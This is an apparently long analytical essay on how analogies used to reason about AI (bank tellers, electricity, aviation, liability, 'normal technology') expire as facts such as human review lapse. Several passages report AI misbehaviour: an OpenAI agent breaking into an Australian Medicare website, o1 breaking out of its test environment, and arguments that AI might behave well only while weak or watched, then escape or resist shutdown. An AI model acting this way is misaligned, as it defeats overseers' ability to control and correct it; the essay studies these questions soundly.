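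If a machine removes a share s of the labour in each unit of output, the number of jobs holds steady only if output grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

The number of tellers needed per branch fell by 35 percent, so banks needed 54 percent more branches to keep every teller's job. In the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth, so output had to grow fiftyfold to keep every weaver's job. The number of weavers rose anyway, because people bought far more cloth when it was cheap. Few people would file more tax returns if filing became cheaper, so demand probably wouldn't protect tax preparers' jobs in the same way.

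The tellers' story applies to AI only if demand grows enough to make up for the labour saved. AI must also leave some work that only a person can do and that the extra customers still need. If cash machines had done everything a teller does, new branches would have created no teller jobs.

The number of American tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine*, a history from the University of Michigan's Ford School. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 339,200 in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13 percent by 2035. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the drop is far too large for that to explain it. The Bureau says that teller jobs had grown because banks opened new branches, and that banks have since been closing branches as customers moved online.

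*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Banks closed more branches than they opened in every year from 2010 to 2023. Customers who bank by phone visit less often and can easily move their money to a bank that pays more interest, so a branch near them earns less. The paper also attributes the earlier expansion to deregulation, which led banks to merge. If deregulation would have produced many of the new branches even without cash machines, the machines did less to protect tellers' jobs than is usually claimed.

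Customers kept coming to the branch after cash machines took over part of the teller's job, but the phone removed most of their reasons to come, so the background fact lapsed in the banking case itself. An AI system that drafts replies for a support worker to send is like the cash machine, because the customer still deals with a person. If an AI agent handles the whole complaint, customers no longer need the support worker, and the cash machine is no longer a reason to think her job is safe. She may still keep it if the firm wins more customers with difficult complaints, or she may move to related work, as Bessen says happened when desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers.

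Bessen also looked beyond tellers, comparing detailed American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Computer use was associated with about 0.9 percent faster job growth a year, but an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is much better evidence than a single story, but it also depends on a background fact, that a person in the occupation sits at the computer. When an agent does the work unattended, it is unclear which occupation counts as using the computer, and therefore which workers should expect the growth.

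### Waiting for electricity

The argument that AI will take decades to raise productivity, because electricity did, depends on the cost of rearranging the factory. If AI agents can fit into an office as it is, electricity's forty-year delay is no longer a reason to expect another. The argument hardly depends on people using AI as a tool or reviewing its work, since factories would have waited about as long if their motors had run unsupervised.

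However, electricity from utilities also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914, and either obstacle might have been enough to delay the gains. In such cases the test can mislead. The delay would remain if electricity were cheap but the buildings were old, and it might remain if the buildings were new but electricity were expensive, so neither obstacle would seem to matter. Imagining both obstacles gone corrects this error. AI may also face several obstacles that could each delay its use. An agent might learn the unwritten parts of a bank clerk's job and still sit unused because the bank's lawyers worry about who pays for its mistakes.

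### Learning from accidents

Flying became much safer over several decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that shared accident databases get much of the credit. Specialist teams investigate accidents and publish what they find, so one airline's crash can change how every airline maintains its planes. AI may become safe in the same way.

People can learn from accidents only if the accidents are limited enough that an industry and a public survive to learn from them, somebody reports them, and engineers can find the cause and correct it in other systems. Aviation would not have improved as it did if airlines had kept their crashes secret, however skilled the engineers were.

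Human review of each action isn't on the list, since passengers never inspected the engines. Review still matters indirectly, because people have to notice an accident before they can report it. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare website.

AI incident reporting has never been as good as aviation's, so the analogy has little support here that could lapse. The AI Incident Database records patrol robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, but *From Incidents to Insights* points out that such databases lack aviation's investigators. This could be fixed. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add independent investigators to the EU's reporting rules and to separate reporting from liability. It argues that without independence,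 operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicize them.

Whether AI failures are correctable is harder to judge. An aircraft type flies for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to the rest of the fleet for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a lesson about the old model may not apply to the new one. But a company can change every copy of a model on its servers in an afternoon, which no airline can do with its planes.

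As AI becomes more capable, the background fact most likely to lapse is that accidents stay limited. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps a dispute between Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, and a more optimistic opponent. The optimist's analogy is the turbojet, which engineers made reliable by improving it step by step. Yampolskiy's is the perpetual-motion machine, which no amount of improvement will make work. He argues that a history of recoverable mistakes is no guide to extinction, which leaves no second chance. The paper traces the choice between these analogies to a forecast about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, a question that a better analogy won't settle.

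Yampolskiy's point is also limited to the worst accidents. Companies can still learn from an agent that deletes the wrong files, and those lessons may make ordinary failures rarer. But they give little reason to expect that nobody will ever make an unrecoverable mistake.

### Who should pay for the damage

The reasoning that made Buick responsible for a defective wheel suggests that AI developers should be responsible for defective systems. Because this conclusion is about what the law ought to do, the test changes slightly. We now ask whether there would still have been good reason to hold Buick responsible if the background fact had been absent.

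Buick's duty would have been harder to justify if every buyer had taken the car to an expert inspector before driving it, because the inspector could have caught the bad wheel before it injured anyone. A person who reviews an AI system's output is in the inspector's position. So as human review lapses, the case for holding developers responsible gets stronger, while the spreadsheet argument fails.

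Greater autonomy weakens another part of the comparison. A carmaker can foresee how a wheel will break, but a developer may be unable to foresee what an agent will do forty steps into a task on somebody else's computers. A court would have to decide whether a harmful choice was a defect or a mistake that even a well-made agent sometimes makes. The customer may also have given the agent instructions, passwords and a budget. The claim that developers should answer for careless design and testing still holds, but it doesn't imply that they should pay for everything their agents do. The analogy has partly become law in the European Union, where a 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product.

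Some researchers prefer a nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how the rules for nuclear accidents often make a plant's operator liable, cap that liability and require insurance. This analogy depends little on how autonomous AI is, but it does depend on there being a small number of known operators. A company that runs its own model on its own servers is a known operator, but thousands of firms running copies of an open model are harder to find and even harder to insure.

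### When a fact lapses in only some places

When human review has lapsed in software firms but not in hospitals, people who go on talking about "AI" in general will run into trouble even if neither place changes any further. Suppose people catch 70 percent of AI errors in hospitals and 10 percent in software firms, and each accounts for half of the errors. Together they catch 40 percent. If software's share of the errors then grows to 80 percent, the figure falls to 22 percent, although nobody has become less careful. (Real hospitals may not deserve the 70 percent, given how easily wrong advice misled doctors in experiments.)

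An analogy is more likely to expire if it depends on all of its background facts than if any one of them is enough to support it. If two facts each have a 70 percent chance of lasting five years, independently of each other, an analogy that depends on both has a 49 percent chance of still being justified after five years. An analogy that either fact could support has a 91 percent chance. But independence is doubtful for AI, because more capable agents could weaken human review and speed up adoption at the same time. If two facts always lapse together, both analogies are equally likely to fail.

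### Employees, corporations and trading programs

When one analogy expires, another is usually available. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes a "dazzling range" of comparisons in policy debates, and says that haste to use or reject them causes confusion about how to evaluate them. A replacement depends on its own background facts, which also need checking.

An agent that works alone all day seems more like an employee than a spreadsheet. But employers can leave staff unsupervised partly because staff want to keep their jobs and reputations, and it is unclear whether anything comparable restrains an agent. Employees also make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same kind of invoice at once. A manager who spot-checks a few employees' work and trusts the rest therefore can't safely assume that doing the same with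 agents will limit the damage.

Corporations are a precedent for granting legal personhood to something other than a human being. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts how the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered this precedent when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. He rejected it because corporations still seemed to him to need the rights and property of human beings. A more autonomous AI would have fewer people behind its decisions, so it would fit the precedent less well.

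Automated trading looks more promising, since programs have bought and sold shares for decades without anyone approving each order. They sometimes go badly wrong, as in 2012, when a faulty program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. But the orders go through exchanges, which can halt trading and occasionally cancel trades afterwards. A company that hosts an AI model can likewise cut off an agent that misbehaves, if it notices in time, although it can't recall emails the agent has already sent. No such company can cut off an open model running on a stranger's machine.

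### Should people stop using these analogies?

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of comparisons for explaining AI risk, refers readers to the AI researcher Matthew Barnett's warning about how such comparisons mislead. Barnett thinks people should mostly stop arguing about AI risk by analogy. When someone compares AI to an alien or a baby chimpanzee, listeners assume there is a worked-out model of how AI will behave, and often there isn't one. People also choose the comparison that suits their conclusion. A charming young chimpanzee may attack its owner as an adult, but Barnett asks why AI shouldn't be compared to a golden retriever instead. He accepts analogies as illustrations, and would accept them as evidence if someone had looked for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit the conclusion.

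The same complaint applies to reassuring analogies. An account of bank tellers that stops in 2010 relies on a convenient case, or at least a convenient end date. Bessen's comparison of occupations comes closer to what Barnett asks for.

Some critics replied that direct arguments about future AI also rely on comparisons. Nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet, and anyone who extrapolates from current trends assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. This is true, but it only shows that direct arguments can go wrong as well as analogies.

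The best reply is that we should judge an analogy by the particular point it supports. Golden retrievers are safe to keep largely because breeders selected dogs for gentleness over many generations. A hand-raised chimpanzee has had a kind upbringing but no such breeding. People who choose different animals for the analogy therefore disagree about whether training shapes an AI system's dispositions as deeply as breeding shapes a dog's, or only as much as a kind upbringing shapes a chimpanzee's. Comparing the two animals was a quick way to find this question. Researchers can now drop both, which is close to what Barnett wanted, and investigate the question by testing how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

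## What reasons are there to expect these facts to lapse or to last?

A hospital that signs a ten-year contract for an AI system because its older medical software worked well is assuming, among other things, that its doctors will still check the output in year ten. Anyone who uses an analogy to plan ahead makes similar assumptions about the future. The best-known argument about such assumptions is over whether AI is a "normal technology".

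### The case for normal technology

The phrase comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to remain a tool that people control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product, and argues that each step has its own speed limit. Safety is one cause of delay. In earlier work, they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as who will commit another crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex software can fail in ways its makers didn't test for. The medical records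 company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The model had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that comes too late to warn the doctor.

Learning from experience is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to master chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, but that process took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for a public road.

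Even Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading defenders of the normal view, expect people to stop approving every action an AI system takes. They think this kind of review either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect more reliance on audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a system can access, and they predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Their position supports an analogy that depends only on someone being able to stop the system, but not one that depends on someone reading each output.

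They also doubt that AI can far outdo people at most real-world tasks. Fast calculation decides chess games, but much of the error in forecasting an election comes from chance, and they think trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

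In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that people and organizations will set the pace. But they now say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and they are starting an organization whose work will include measuring progress towards it. They don't think AI has reached that point yet. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

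### The fastest adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, makes some of the sharpest criticisms. Its writers, who include the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious organizations, while the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

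Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys must have had different questions or very different respondents. Either way, a doctor who asks for a second opinion has her own opinion to compare it with, so widespread use of this kind would not show that human review had lapsed.

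The AI Futures Project has a stronger case about AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Its argument depends mainly on what AI companies, governments and armed forces do, so if AI research speeds up inside a few firms, slow adoption by the average business hardly matters. Adoption by the average employer does matter a great deal to the argument that workers will have time to adjust. Slow adoption could therefore lapse as a premise in arguments about who controls advanced AI but last in arguments about bookkeepers' jobs.

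The disagreement about AI that improves itself is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the difficulty of experimenting on people. The AI Futures Project replies that some of those obstacles depend on how AI works now. It points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the two decades spent training self-driving cars. It argues that future AI may also learn from much less data, and that very capable AI could help its makers influence the bureaucracies that slow them down. Both claims about future AI are guesses, but the teenager example does show that the long training of self-driving cars is weak evidence that all future systems will learn as slowly.

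### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys such systems within a decade, AI will no longer be normal. They disagree largely about when and how that could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there will still be many jobs in 50 years where people outperform the best AI, while their three co-authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

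Their shared picture of the years before strong AGI is already partly in doubt. It describes AI as mostly a tool that can't operate autonomously for long periods, yet agents at the leading companies now work for hours at a time. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. They could reasonably reply that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problems, but the statement didn't include either condition.

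AI can stop being used as a tool in some workplaces while it still does worse than a competent person at many things, so waiting for strong AGI is a poor way to decide when to drop an analogy. *AI 2027* partly allows for this in a footnote, which says that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

### Lessons from weaker systems

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes only while an AI system is too weak to stop them from switching it off or retraining it. The methods they develop in that period must then work on the first system strong enough to resist, because a failure might leave nobody alive to try again.

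Someone who expects the next model to be safe because the last one was safe is arguing by analogy from one AI system to another. But the earlier model may have behaved well because it had no better option, and that background fact would no longer hold for a model that could escape.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AI is unlikely to stay a passive tool, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and because customers want agents and so companies do too. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That shows initiative in finishing a task, but a system can be very inventive about its task and still let people correct it.

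Narayanan and Kapoor object that organizations don't hand important decisions to untried systems. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never be trusted with more responsibility. This argument works well for an AI that takes orders too literally, but less well for one that behaves well only while it is weak or under observation, since it would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. The AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are useful for systems near human level but expects them to fail against much stronger ones.

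Another objection is that AI improves in small steps, so the last model that couldn't escape will closely resemble the first one that can. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a small gain in ability may bring a large gain in opportunity, just as a key that is nearly the right shape doesn't open the door but the right one does. Still, if escape comes in degrees, people should see partial failures first, and to some extent they have. For example, OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare website and could respond, though the eight-week delay makes this only mildly reassuring.

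Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest as an undercutting defeater, in Pollock's sense. It weakens the inference that future models will be safe because today's are, but it can't show by itself that future models will be dangerous. That conclusion also requires evidence that a strong AI would want something its makers don't.

### Competition and reliability

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool-like AI would lose to agents, for one economic reason and one about intelligence. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, so a rival that lets the machine act can be faster and cheaper. An agent can also learn more, because it chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run.

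The point about intelligence has held up only partly. Today's agents got much of their ability from learning to predict the next piece of existing text, which involves no actions, and were trained by trial and error afterwards. But this history makes it easier for tools to become agents. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run a company's accounts, depending on the software around it and the permissions people give it.

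The point about money runs into the demand for reliability. Some simple arithmetic shows when a firm that cares only about cost should stop checking. Suppose reviewing an invoice costs c, an uncaught error costs L, reviewers catch a share q of the errors, and the agent gets a share e of invoices wrong. Review then pays for itself if

q × e × L > c

If reviewing an invoice costs $2, an uncaught error costs $500, and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, review saves money as long as the agent makes more than about one error in 150 invoices. At one error in 1,000, the firm spends $2 per invoice to save an average of 30 cents.

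The need for reliability can keep human review in place for years, but not necessarily for good. Self-driving cars offer some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI fails in the market, and they point out that the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which sold its self-driving unit. They are right that carelessness hurt Cruise and Uber. But Waymo's caution also earned it permission to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

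Competition doesn't push every product toward autonomy. Most software still does nothing until someone opens it, and few people want a word processor that sends letters without being asked. Gwern's argument is strongest where acting quickly is worth money and a human intermediary adds little except delay.

### Facts that people can choose

If a regulator or a court raised the firm's cost for each wrong payment in the invoice example from $500 to $5,000, review would still be worth paying for at an error rate of one in 1,000. Governments can also require review whatever it costs, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems. Airliners have had autopilots for generations, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit because regulators require it.

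Public opposition can also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, where fear of local accidents produced a backlash that severely limited the industry in many countries. Technical promise alone would have been a poor basis for predicting how widely reactors would spread.

Choices are easy to reverse, though. Anthropic changed the default for many Claude Code users on a single day in August, and EU lawmakers postponed their oversight rules before they took effect. A law can also keep reviewers in place without making them good at catching errors.

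Some people who predict slow change are also trying to speed it up. Clinical trials may limit how fast AI can improve medicine, and Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be made faster. If they succeed, one of the reasons for their forecast will weaken. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so anyone who uses it as a forecast is also assuming that enough people will follow the advice.

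### What the forecasters missed

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize was about 2054.

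Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40 percent on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The largest errors in Todd's account came from people forecasting further ahead.

These misses also aren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and the slow trend. The speed-up continued, and one surprise of that kind makes a whole list of benchmark forecasts too low.

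We can learn much less about diffusion from the record, because a benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test. Revenue is a closer measure of use, and forecasters underestimated it too. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But a few very heavy customers can produce a lot of revenue. The most direct measure in Todd's list is the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, which was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expected capabilities to advance quickly but diffuse slowly would have predicted both well.

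### The chicken's mistake

Any forecast that a fact will last or lapse is itself an induction. Bertrand Russell illustrated the danger of induction in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

The chicken's record was perfect, and one standard formula for learning from such records makes its position look even worse. After n mornings with food and none without, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of food on the next morning at

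(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 100 mornings the chance is about 99 percent, and the chicken is most confident on its last morning. The rule assumes that each morning is like another draw from the same urn, so the chicken can't use it to predict that somebody is about to replace the urn.

People usually tell this story against those who expect things to stay the same, but it applies equally to those who expect a trend to continue. "Technologies have always spread over decades" and "AI's time horizon doubles every few months" both describe the past, and either pattern could stop. Always predicting a break is unreliable too, since a chicken that expected death every day would have been wrong a hundred times.

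Bertrand Russell's chicken expected food because the man had fed it every day, but it needed to know why he was feeding it. He was fattening it to eat, which explained both why he fed it and why he would stop. Human review of AI may be similar in some offices. People check an agent closely because it is new and makes mistakes. As it improves, they find fewer mistakes and the checking starts to look like a waste of time, so each uneventful month makes the next month's review less likely. If the law requires a hospital to check, however, a long record with few mistakes is no reason to stop.

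### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that even a perfect record doesn't settle what to expect. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both patterns equally well. But an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does.

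Forecasters regularly face a milder version of the grue problem. Suppose a model scores 2 percent on a test one year and 4 percent the next. It has gained two points and also doubled its score, so the forecast for the following year could be 6 percent or 8. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, not one from 10 to 12.

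Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a history of successful use in predictions, such as "green". This is of limited help with AI, because it favours familiar categories like "office software" when the question is whether those categories still fit. Norton's approach is more useful. On his account, we are justified in expecting emeralds to be green because their colour comes from traces of metals such as chromium in the crystal, and chromium is unaffected by when anyone first looks at the stone.

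Both sides of the AI debate have to give reasons for their predictions. Someone who says that review will end in 2030 has to name something that will have changed by then, such as the cost of checking or the agent's error rate, and someone who says it will continue has to name something that will keep it in place.

### What supports the supporting facts?

Critics of Norton's theory argue that it leads to a regress. If every induction needs a fact to justify it, and we usually learn that fact by another induction, then that induction needs its own fact, and so on. If the chain never ends, nothing seems to have been justified.

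Norton replies that inductive support forms a network rather than a chain, with many facts supporting one another somewhat as the stones of an arch do. Radiocarbon dating is one of his examples. Living things take in a little radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left shows how long ago they died. This assumes we know how much of it the air used to contain. Scientists checked that against tree rings, which they can count year by year, and corrected their dates. Radiocarbon in turn helps them place pieces of old wood whose rings don't join up with the known sequence. Neither method is the foundation of the other, and a serious error in either would probably show up as a disagreement between them.

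False beliefs can also support one another, as they do in conspiracy theories. Norton's answer depends on the network being tied to observation in many places, so that false parts eventually conflict with what people observe. Forecasts about AI have fewer such ties than radiocarbon dating does, because nobody can yet check a claim about 2035 against what happens that year.

The network also shows where a forecast is fragile. Malpractice law, professional codes and doctors' habits all support the expectation that doctors will keep checking AI's advice, but all three depend partly on the same belief, that a doctor's judgment makes patients safer. If good trials showed that doctors made the advice worse, insurers, professional bodies and the doctors themselves might all change their minds within a few years.

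### "Later AI will be different"

If firms still review their agents' work in 2028, people who expect these facts to lapse can say that the agents weren't advanced enough yet. They can say the same at any later date, because there will always be later AI to wait for, so a failed prediction would never prove them wrong.

The normal view is also hard to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. If impacts take decades, a few quiet years support the thesis, but a few dramatic inventions don't count against it. The word "normal" is also broad. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that humanlike machine minds would start a debate about consciousness and legal rights, and that this is hard to imagine as normal.

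A claim about the distant future can be testable even if we have to wait for the result. Edmond Halley predicted the return of a comet that he didn't live to see, and astronomers could check his prediction because he had said roughly when the comet would come. The claim that later AI will be different becomes testable when its defender says which ability will make the difference, which fact will lapse as a result, where, and how soon afterwards.

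Suppose one person gives an 80 percent chance that most firms will stop reviewing invoices within two years of AI agents reaching an error rate of one invoice in 1,000, and another person gives it 20 percent. If agents reach that rate and most firms are still reviewing invoices two years later, the first person gave that outcome a 20 percent chance and the second gave it 80 percent. Someone who began by trusting them equally should now think the second is four times as likely to be right. If agents never reach that rate, neither forecast is tested, though any forecast that they would reach it by a given date was wrong. Someone who said only that firms would stop eventually gave no odds for the two-year period, so what happens in it can't count for or against their claim.

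Both camps have partly done this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. They graded their own work, but they had published the numbers in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

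Narayanan and Kapoor's easiest prediction to check is that AI won't become meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by Scott Alexander, reports that an AI came third, behind two people, in a recent Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions on world events. Alexander estimated that on the separate scale Metaculus uses to rate forecasters, the best AI systems stood at about 31 in July and top professionals at 36. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, AI would draw level in about six months. That wouldn't refute the prediction, because AI would have to do meaningfully better than people, not just match them. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The two sides should first agree on whether the human team may consult an AI forecaster, because a team that can copy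 the AI's answers will never lose to it by much.

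## How can an analogy be given a date and conditions of expiry?

Someone who relies on an analogy can record when they last checked its background facts (a date-stamp) and what would make them withdraw it (an expiry condition). Few people do this for analogies, but people in other fields have had to do much the same for military plans, flood defences, a rent law and claims about the safety of AI models.

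### Military plans and their assumptions

The research organization RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when the world is changing fast, as it was when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan.

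In assumption-based planning, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's plans, and it is important if the plans would change significantly without it. Planners look for plausible events, within the period the plan covers, that would make the assumption false. For each vulnerable assumption, they name signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. They also choose shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it does.

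An office that uses AI to draft payments because it trusts its clerks to check them could follow the same steps. It assumes that the clerks compare each draft with the original order. That could stop being true if the number of drafts tripled with no more clerks to check them. A signpost would be a week in which clerks approve drafts faster than anyone could read them. Hiring another clerk would be a shaping action, and installing checking software before anyone needs it would be a hedging action.

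To plan a hedge, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing and exploring a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. This is good advice for users of analogies too, because someone who has only ever thought of AI as a kind of spreadsheet may have no idea what to believe about it once the comparison stops working.

The assumption behind an analogy is often hard to notice. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which introduces a later book by Dewar, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar's book concentrates on assumptions that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing". The background facts an analogy depends on are load-bearing in this sense.

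There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can show an improvement in the short term, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. But planners could find it useful even if it doesn't improve their plans.

### A sea wall without a fixed end date

Engineers often know what water level a flood defence can withstand but not what year the water will reach it. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, write that policies have an uncertain design life. A policy reaches what they call an adaptation tipping point when changing conditions stop it from meeting its objectives. Planners draw the possible policies as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis, to see which policies they could switch to before the current one reaches its tipping point.

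Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. The wall will last a century if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, but only 50 years if it rises a centimetre a year. If raising the wall takes 15 years, the council has to start building by the time the sea has risen 42.5 centimetres at the slower rate, or 35 centimetres at the faster rate.

Expiry conditions for analogies must also leave enough time to respond. If an office takes six months to hire and train new reviewers, it needs a warning at least six months before its current reviewers can no longer keep up. Such a warning may be harder to arrange than one for a sea wall, because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges record it, while an office can end its review of payments in an afternoon by changing a setting.

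### A rent law and its emergency

During the First World War, people moved to Washington faster than builders could house them. In 1919 Congress let a commission limit rents in the city for two years. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1921 as a temporary response to an emergency, and Congress extended it twice. The owners of an apartment building called the Chastleton then sued to stop an order cutting their rents, arguing that the emergency had ended.

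In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law depending on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change", even if it was valid when Congress passed it. Congress had declared that the emergency still existed, and courts usually respect such declarations. But Holmes held that a court can't ignore an obvious mistake, and that a declaration about the future is only a prophecy.

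Holmes said that, based on the facts the judges knew, the law had lost its force by 1924. But the disputed order was issued earlier, so the Court reversed the judgment and left a lower court to find out what conditions in Washington had been when the order was issued. AI could raise the same difficulty. Doctors may have checked an AI system's advice when their hospital bought the system, but stopped by the time it harmed a patient. Anyone deciding whether the hospital acted reasonably would then need evidence from both dates.

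### Claims that a model is too weak to do harm

AI companies sometimes argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An inability argument like this can be sound, but it is likely to expire as models improve.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that, as of summer 2025, there was very little risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. One of its main claims was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. The report also specified which other models the conclusion covered. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. But it wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence would change the conclusion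 if it turned out to be wrong, which is close to asking for an expiry condition.

METR also thought that Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long software tasks in a very expensive setup, such as one that runs the model 1,000 times and takes a vote. METR didn't think this would make the model dangerous, but it means that an existing model can gain abilities when someone improves the software around it, so the date-stamp should name that software as well.

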